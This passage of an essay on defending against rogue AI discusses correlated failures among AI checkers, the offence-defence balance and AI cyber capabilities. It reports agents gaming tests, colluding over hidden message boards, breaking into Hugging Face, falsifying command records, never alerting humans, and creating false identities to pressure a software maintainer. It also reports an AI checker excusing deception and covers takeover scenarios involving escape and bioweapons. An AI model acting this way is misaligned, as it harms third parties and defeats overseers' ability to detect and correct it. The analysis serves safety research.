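| 20% | 2% | 2% | 81% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 37% |

If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, going from three checkers to ten makes almost no difference. Keeping three and reducing the common share to a twentieth would help much more, for example by using checkers from different developers, trained on different data. Copies of one model that see the same evidence are probably near the bottom of the table, because whatever deceives one copy will usually deceive the others.

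The table optimistically assumes that any single checker can stop a system. If each of the three gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless systems, and these errors are independent, together they will wrongly stop about 3 per cent of harmless systems. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.03 per cent, but even independent checkers would then miss 2.8 per cent of dangers instead of 0.1 per cent. The reader who proposed the stop signal suggested a compromise in which the switch operates if one overseer is very worried or several are moderately worried.

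### When the failure is deliberate

The reader who raised the problem of independence also objected that AGIs would not fail by accident. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether data has changed, catches nearly all random errors, but someone who alters the data on purpose can alter the checksum to match. A misaligned AGI would likewise look for whatever its overseers miss. The reader therefore thought AGI safety was closer to security than to reliability engineering, and expected failures that multiplying the probabilities would suggest were almost impossible.

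A dangerous plan chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all three independent checkers. But if a rogue AI can think of a thousand plans, the chance that at least one gets past is 63 per cent, and with five thousand it is over 99 per cent. If the rogue AI has its own copies of the checkers, it can test every plan in private and use one that works. Keeping the checkers secret and changing them often would make this harder.

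AIs might also cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. The same reader thought AGIs could coordinate even without communicating, presumably because similar systems can predict what the others will do. Such cooperation would be worse than a common blind spot, because an AI overseer that recognised the danger would deliberately not report it.

The reader who favoured stop signals accepted that failures could be related, but hoped that hundreds of different safeguards, each catching only some problems, would leave a rogue AI few ways past them. One might detect unusual use of computing power, and another might detect parts of the AI that work out how to poison people. The AI would have to guess which safeguards existed and avoid them all, and people could build more safeguards to detect that planning. Wentworth doubted this would work if the safeguards were AIs that nobody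 understood. He thought they could all fail at once, without any deception, when the AI they were watching began to think in a new way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

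OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The test's developers had meant every target program to be breakable in the intended way, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are not. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for others. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

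Most hoped to find out how the test was scored so they could make a false solution look genuine. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. But OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have passed with an answer they found in the first few hours.

The sequence of events, mainly from OpenAI's technical report, was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
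|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misusing an internal system in an earlier run of the test. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the system and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and begin to reach the internet. |
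| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

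The alert of 27 June shows that any plan relying on a checker's alarm also depends on people acting on it. A monitoring tool raised the alert and staff traced the activity to the agents, but the people responding did not think it serious enough to stop the run. That decision is a common cause in the formula for shared flaws, because it would have made three working alarms as ineffective as one.

### Whether any agent objected or raised the alarm

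The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent thought this would be manipulative and vetoed it, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

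No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few reported problems on the message board instead. One called for urgent containment after finding a private key in some logs, but it was addressing other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack.

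If each of the 700 attacking agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance of none doing so would have been about one in 1,100. Either each agent's chance was well below 1 per cent, or the agents were so alike that their decisions were far from independent. In either case, the large number of agents did not protect Hugging Face.

The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined in. One justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, occasionally under pressure from others. AI checkers that could see each other's verdicts might lose their independence in the same way, so it would be safer for each to decide before learning what the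 others had decided.

This is strong evidence that AIs can cooperate in wrongdoing without a human plan, but weaker evidence about how AIs would behave if people appointed them as guards. OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch one another or given them a way to report problems. It had also removed protections that it uses in its products, and it says its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test that claim, though they think the usual filters on hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A defending AGI would have orders to look for danger and somebody to report it to, but it might not obey those orders if the danger came from copies of itself.

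### A model as investigator of its relatives

The investigation provided some evidence on that question. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was investigating. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

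Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out. Sol could mislead them without any loyalty to other AIs, because it found the same excuses convincing as the agent it was checking. If both think that other agents' approval makes a deception acceptable, neither will report it, and the result for someone relying on Sol as a checker would be much the same as if Sol were loyal to the other agent.

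The agents had also falsified some of the recorded results of their commands. Sol identified 96 transcripts in which this had happened, about 7 per cent of the total, and missed several others. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests and easy to recognise. But if a rogue AI can alter the records that every checker reads, even very different checkers can fail together.

Still, Sol was useful to the investigators, who had six days and say they could not have done the work in that time without AI. Much of what is known about the agents' misconduct comes from an AI built by the same company, which counts against Wentworth's view that an AI overseer adds little. In this case, the investigators could also read selected passages and question Sol's conclusions, and they had time to do so because the attack was over.

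### Copies of one model and systems built differently

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI model. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that it trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI also says the model was in training while agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board. These agents shared their parameters and much of their training, and many faced the same problem of an impossible task, so it would be surprising if they had behaved independently.

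The incident shows that hundreds of copies can join in the same misconduct, and that a laboratory can't make its defence safe by running more copies of the defender. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AGI from the first laboratory would side with one from the fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the cooperation extended beyond a single model, but both models came from the same developer and were working on the same test. Two AGIs with different training and opposing orders might have little reason to help each other.

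Hugging Face's response is better evidence on this point. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the attack through a system that uses language models to pick out serious warnings from routine ones. It then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, and ran it on its own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

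GLM-5.2, a differently built model, therefore helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, and there is no sign that it protected them. But this was a limited test of whether it would side with them, because it was reading records after the attack and the agents had no chance to recruit it. The commercial models failed because their safeguards all treated a request to analyse an attack as a request to carry one out, which shows that systems from separate companies can share a weakness. METR's investigators had the same trouble with Sol until OpenAI switched off its filters for them.

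Hugging Face's security staff also worked for a different organisation from the one running the agents. They had detected the intrusion and cut off access by 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. They were partly lucky, because many of the agents, including the main organisers, had stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine.

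Developers could measure how independent two checkers are by testing both on the same set of known dangers. If each missed 10 per cent and their errors were unrelated, about 1 per cent of the dangers would get past both. If 3 per cent got past both, roughly a quarter of each checker's misses would have a common cause, and adding more checkers with the same weakness could not reduce the share that got past all of them below about 2.4 per cent. Like the alignment tests, this test could not reproduce a real chance for two AGIs to take over together.

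## How the offence-defence balance decides the outcome

A defending AGI that never sides with a rogue can still lose to it. Suppose the fifth laboratory's AGI goes rogue and needs one unit of effort to cause a catastrophe that takes fifty units to prevent. A loyal defender with ten times the rogue's resources would fail.

### The required ratio

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) described the ease of attack in terms of how much each side gets for what it spends and how much a side gains by moving first. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), most later writers have considered only spending. For example, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs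 to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

For a defending AI it is more convenient to turn this fraction upside down. The required ratio, R, is the number of units of defensive effort needed to offset one unit of offensive effort. In the example R is a third, which is very good for the defender. If A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, the defence holds when

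D ≥ R × A

Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also compares attack with defence, using computing power as a rough measure of effort. He accepts that AI might help attackers more than defenders, which would raise R, the ratio of defensive to offensive resources needed for safety. For example, if R is 2 today, and AI makes each unit of attack six times as effective but each unit of defence only three times, R rises to 4. Barak is hopeful only if aligned systems dominate unaligned ones, and in this example they would need twice as large an advantage in resources to do so.

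He also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. This is plausible for guns and bombs, but a contagious pathogen is probably an exception because it keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it.

R also depends on how much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that even if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, it doesn't follow that $6 million just offsets $2 million. In their example, half a border wall achieves little because attackers go round it, so a defender who doubles the budget and closes the gap gets much more than twice the protection. France left such gaps in the Maginot Line, partly to save money, and Germany exploited them in 1940.

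### Why growing effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out for software. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the program's developers don't know about. Their model has three steps:

1. A program contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them until none are left. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D.
2. The two searches are unrelated, so the defender has found any given flaw with probability D/N.
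3. A flaw that the defender has found is useless to the attacker.

The attacker is therefore left, on average, with this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender misses most of the flaws the attacker finds. As both search more, the defender finds a larger share of all the flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

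R also rises and then falls as the attacker's effort increases. Suppose the defender wants to leave the attacker with one usable flaw on average. If the attacker spends 1.25 units of effort, the defender needs 20, so R is 16. If the attacker spends 2 units, the defender needs 50, and R rises to 25. But against 10 units the defender needs only 90, so R falls to 9, and against 100 units it needs 99, so R is about 1. An attacker with a thousand units would do no better than one with a hundred, because there are only a hundred flaws.

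AI tools that make flaws easier to find have the same effect as more effort on both sides. If the model is right, they will help attackers at first and defenders later, provided they become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that defenders could also benefit from the start if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will tend to find the same flaws and the attacker will have fewer that the defender has missed. Similarity between AI systems can therefore help the defence, although it is a weakness when one system has to check another.

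Missile defence shows that the balance doesn't always shift in the defender's favour. Suppose an interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target, and a ship fires two at each incoming missile. Nine per cent of the missiles get through, or on average about one in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of a hundred. To keep that average below one, the ship needs two interceptors per missile against ten missiles but four per missile against a hundred. This ratio, R, keeps rising because the ship can't fill the whole sky with interceptors, whereas a software company can in principle find every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms may resemble either case, depending on whether a defending swarm can cover all the airspace around its target.

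### Equal effort, extra effort and damage

People often say that a technology "favours offence" without specifying whether they mean that attackers win when both sides make equal effort, that attackers gain more than defenders from extra effort, or that one successful attack does great damage. The software model shows that a technology can favour offence in one of these senses but not in another.

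With equal effort, the attacker has 16 usable flaws whether each side has found 20 or 80. But when each has found 20, one more unit of effort by the attacker adds 0.8 of a usable flaw, while one more by the defender removes only 0.2. When each has found 80, these figures are reversed. A laboratory deciding whether to give its defending AGI more computing power needs to know the effect of further effort, which it can't learn from the result at equal effort alone.

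The two figures also don't measure how much harm an attack would do. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely, but it also tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and their wars are large. This result assumes that a quick defeat does little harm, but a quick defeat by a rogue AGI could kill everybody.

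How complete a defence has to be depends on the damage an attack could do. Suppose the attacker finds 50 of the 100 flaws and needs ten that the defender has missed in order to succeed. A defender who finds 90 will usually be safe, because the attacker will have found only about five of the remaining ten. If a single flaw is enough, even a defender who has found 99 has a 50 per cent chance of losing. R is therefore much higher when one success would be fatal, even though the program and the searchers are the same.

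### Where the model stops applying to AI

The defender catches up in the software model because the list of flaws is finite, but programmers who keep changing a program can keep adding flaws. If they add twenty a month and the defender finds fifteen, the defender never catches up. An AGI might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had thought to defend against, so even a defender who had fixed every known flaw could still be vulnerable.

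In the model, finding a flaw also counts as removing it. This is nearly true for a company that can update its own servers overnight, but much less true for a pathogen, because a laboratory can sequence a virus's genome in hours and still have no vaccine. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens, terrorism and attacks that trick people, such as phishing, to later work.

The model also has only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they had not studied this in depth. In a conflict between AGIs, the attacker could use computers stolen in the first round to search harder in the second, or could disable the defender before it responded. Jervis included this advantage of moving first in the offence-defence balance, but most later writers set it aside.

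The model's most serious problem may be that it measures both sides' effort in the same units. A rogue AGI much more capable than the defender might find flaws that the defender could not. If five of the hundred flaws were of this kind, the defender would find at most 95 however much computing power it had, and R for the last five would be infinite. The first laboratory's AGI could face this problem whenever a later system was more intelligent.

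### Whether the weakest domain decides

R can be low in one domain, such as software, and high in another, such as biology. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) propose a "single domain theorem": an attacker who can win in one domain defeats the whole defence if winning there is enough for a takeover. They suggest that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough. They rate biology as strongly favouring attack at present and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, but describe these ratings as speculative.

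Suppose that five domains each offer a complete route to takeover. Defenders have a 1 per cent chance of failing in each of four, and a 30 per cent chance of failing in the fifth. If the risks are independent and the rogue tries every route, the chance that it succeeds somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 33 per cent

Perfect defences in the four strong domains would lower the total risk only to 30 per cent, while halving the risk in the weak domain would lower it to 18 per cent. If a rogue AI could try only one route and knew the odds, it would choose the weak domain, and work on the other four would make no difference.

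The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose R is 1 in four of the domains and 20 in the fifth, and the rogue has one unit of effort to use in any of them. A defender that must prepare for all five at once needs 24 units. One that can see which attack is coming, and move its resources there in time, needs only 20. With ten units, it would be safe in four domains but lose in the fifth. Comparing the total resources of aligned and unaligned systems, as Barak does, can therefore make people look safer than they are. Early warning helps more if the domains are equally hard to defend. If R were 5 in all of them, the defender would need 25 units without warning but only 5 with it.

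The theorem is true almost by definition, but people can dispute whether any single domain is enough. In otto.barten and Martin's example, an AI escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. To carry out this plan, the AI has to succeed in at least three domains: computer security, persuasion and the control of weapons.

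When a plan has several necessary steps, the strongest defence matters most. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of three steps and a 1 per cent chance at the fourth, the plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of working. Defenders should therefore look for a step that several routes share. If all five routes in the earlier calculation began with getting a large amount of computing power unnoticed, and a rogue AI managed this one time in five, the overall risk would fall from 33 to about 7 per cent without any improvement in biological defences.

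But a rogue may be able to try again, so interrupting a plan helps defenders far more when it leads to the rogue's capture. If the rogue has a 70 per cent chance of completing each of a plan's four steps, one attempt succeeds about 24 per cent of the time, and ten independent attempts give it a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. If every failed attempt also gives defenders a 50 per cent chance of finding the rogue and shutting it down, its chance of ever succeeding is about 39 per cent, even with unlimited attempts.

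The number of steps also depends on the type of attack. otto.barten and Martin describe one in which an AI spends a long time making itself useful to companies and governments, gathers factories and other resources, and finally strikes. In the other type they describe, a less capable AI attacks during or soon after its development, using existing weaknesses in power grids, weapons or banks. An AI might risk this because its developers were about to replace it. Defenders have more chances to interrupt the slow plan, provided they recognise its steps as part of a plan. The hasty attack has fewer steps, but the AI is weaker and more likely to fail, and a failure would warn everyone else.

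People can also recover from some successful attacks. Engineers can restore electricity after a cyberattack, and a bank can cancel fraudulent payments. If the weak domain in the calculation were cybersecurity, and people recovered from two out of three successful attacks before those attacks led to a takeover, the risk there would fall from 30 to 10 per cent and the total from 33 to about 14 per cent. Nobody can recover from an attack that kills everyone, so the single-domain claim is most convincing for weapons that act quickly and spread by themselves.

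### Alarms and locks

Catching a rogue AI after its first mistake depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention in the most dangerous cases. He quotes Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft, as saying that alarms do more than locks to keep burglars out of houses.

Prevention in AI usually means training a model to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the request and needs to succeed only once. If a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, somebody who makes a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Detection can work better than refusal even when it is much less reliable on each request, because the attacker has to escape notice every time. If a monitor notices only 5 per cent of harmful requests, a project that needs a hundred of them has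 a 0.6 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

Barak adds that a refusal doesn't stop a determined person, who can turn to published information or human helpers. It may also turn away mostly people with good reasons for asking, as it would if nine in ten people who asked a certain question about biology had them. A monitor can instead let the answer through and pass the case to an investigator, but this would require companies to know who their customers are.

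The advantage depends on the number of steps. If a plan needs only five suspicious requests, the same monitor misses all of them 77 per cent of the time. The advantage also depends on the misses being independent. An attacker who has found a way of writing that the monitor never detects can make a hundred requests as safely as one. Spreading the requests over a hundred false identities might work just as well, because the monitor could flag a few without linking them to the rest.

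Somebody also has to act on an alarm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and the alarm has to sound before the harm is done.

Barak is writing mainly about people who misuse a company's model. If a rogue AGI runs on stolen computers, or a person runs an open-weight model at home, no company receives requests that it could monitor. Defenders would have to notice the AGI's other activities, such as buying equipment, moving money or breaking into networks, and that would require far more surveillance. Barak accepts that monitoring conflicts with privacy and would make it easier for governments to control people. He also thinks monitoring an AI may take more computing power than running it, which would raise R for any defence built on detection.

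### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, assumes that defence is weak in every domain that matters. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. It releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in large cities, lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill most of the survivors.

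In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that none of this would be as easy as the scenario suggests. He thinks that if AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors that recognise unknown viruses. He estimates that improving air quality could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of three, and modestly boosting people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined eighteenfold reduction.

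Buterin estimates that together these measures would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps ten to twenty, which he says would stop even measles. That is true only towards the upper end of his range. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects roughly fifteen others, so transmission must fall by a factor of more than about fifteen for an outbreak to die out. After a tenfold cut, each person would still infect one and a half others on average, and the outbreak would grow. A designed virus might spread more easily than measles. His figures for the individual measures are also guesses, and they can be multiplied only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

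His argument about software is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's. An AI that finds flaws is dangerous while only the attacker has it, but once everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release a program. He expects some flaws to remain where programmers struggle to define what they want, or where security matters too little to justify the cost, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He bases this partly on a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI-generated survey. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts.

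Buterin would give everyone a loyal personal AI to protect them from an AI that could talk people out of defending themselves. Even if this adviser were "slightly less" superintelligent than the persuader, it could help its owner resist. If it took too long for everyone to get one, he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have them.

These defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone else's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. As in the single-domain problem, failure of any one condition could undo the rest. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only 51 per cent of the time.

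Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful, because it would have a lot to lose. He does not claim that humans would win cleanly. This is a good argument about Consensus-1, but it applies much less to a weak AI that expects to be deleted the following week.

### The answer from the scenario's authors

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that there could be a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including one that used biological weapons. His main objection was that no such company would exist. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal AI advisers, and the leading companies have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business.

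Buterin's argument is mostly about R, while Kokotajlo's reply is mostly about D. A low required ratio doesn't help defenders who have no trustworthy AI. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, added that defensive technology would have to come from AI, and that an alliance of misaligned AIs could fail to invent the parts that mattered. Kokotajlo thought the AIs could do this without arousing suspicion by generously funding every defensive project except the ones that would work.

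The researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company could test the AI by asking human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and comparing these with the AI's own list. A surprising omission from the AI's list would count as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He compared this to OpenAI, whose critics can list reforms it has not made without convincing everyone that it is acting in bad faith.

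Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a six-month lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because the superintelligence would think of something they had not. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson replied that a takeover, like the construction of physical defences, would take years, so six months should not matter much.

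Kokotajlo argued that even strong protection in Buterin's three domains might not be enough. A country such as France could make its electricity grid unhackable and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. An attacker with that much industry can choose a domain where the defender is weaker. Yudkowsky, in the same discussion, doubted that people would build defences in time even where they could. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of AI-induced delusions, and why nobody had built it before the delusions appeared.

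The case of the five laboratories is more favourable to Buterin than *AI 2027* is. The first laboratory's AGI is aligned and a year ahead, so Kokotajlo's objection that nobody has a loyal AI does not apply, and his worry about a six-month lag now applies to the rogue AI instead. The defender could spend the year on the filters, software repairs and personal advisers that Buterin recommends. Buterin calls this armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves, and it has the advantage that it needs no authority over other people's AIs. Kokotajlo also prefers this approach where it is possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everybody body armour, and he thinks superintelligence presents the same problem.

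## What cyberattacks and pandemics show about the balance

Buterin and Kokotajlo were arguing about superintelligent attackers, which nobody has yet faced, but there is evidence about weaker threats. AI systems already break into computer networks and repair them, and the COVID-19 pandemic showed how long the world takes to respond to a new virus.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

In cybersecurity, the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. If an AI finds a flaw that would let a stranger take control of a program, a criminal can exploit it and a developer can repair it. The criminal needs only one working attack. Defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the program's maintainers, who must write, test and publish a repair, called a patch. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch.

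The last step, repairing every affected application, can take the most work. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes an IBM and Red Hat estimate for a hypothetical flaw in a common software component. About 285,000 business applications could be vulnerable, and repairing them separately could take engineers 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours per application.

This delay changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their model treats a flaw as gone once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that only a share i of the defender's repairs are in place when the attack comes. In a program with N flaws, an attacker who has found A of them, against a defender who has found D, is left on average with

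A × (1 − i × D/N)

The table shows the number of usable flaws in a program with 100 flaws if both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every repair is in place | Usable flaws if half the repairs are in place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Extra searching by both sides eventually favours the defender only if more than half the repairs are installed. Even if 60 per cent are installed, the attacker still has 40 usable flaws after both sides have found every flaw. Better AI therefore won't protect a network whose owners install repairs too slowly.

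### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation, measures how well AI systems attack networks without human help. For much of 2026 its best-known test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with four sections and about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

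In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish the simulation. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the model, which also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". In December, AISI added a much harder test, "Zero Energy".

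| Model | Results published in 2026 | Simulation | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | The Last Ones | None (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
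| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The networks in the April and May tests had no defenders and no defensive software. The models started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

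Zero Energy partly answered that. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI secured the network properly, installed automated protection on its computers and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models had to do original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attack. But no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion, AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies use. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended.

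The absence of defenders matters a great deal, because a security team that noticed the intruder would have had hours to cut it off. Some evidence suggests that AI has improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that Astra got a perfect score on individual challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but scored 52 per cent on challenges in avoiding detection, against 51 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attack had four steps, each with an independent 52 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack would go unnoticed about 7 per cent of the time. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so its result and AISI's differ on how much protection is enough.

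Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is his judgement, as nobody has measured the share.

### Agents on the open internet

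In late July 2026, AISI learned by accident how AI agents behave towards real people. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. It also left offers of help and instructions on GitHub, where later agents found and used them.

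AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence that harm resulted. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A faulty prompt had led some agents to think they could not solve the task as intended, but others misbehaved even with the right instructions.

In the worst case, the defence that worked was a person carefully reading a proposed change. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often have only a handful of maintainers, who now have much more to read.

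### What defenders have repaired

AI systems used for defence do some of the extra reading. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave makers of important software access to Mythos Preview before the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

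Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 91 per cent were real, though only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had repaired 75 of these, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

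Six months later, the gap between findings and repairs was wider. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs on 2 November. The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 repairs over the previous two months.

These figures understate what defenders achieved. The ledger appears to leave out repairs partners made to their own software, since Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could credit Anthropic with finding, and some duplicates on the ledger may be flaws that other people had already fixed. But many findings need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess.

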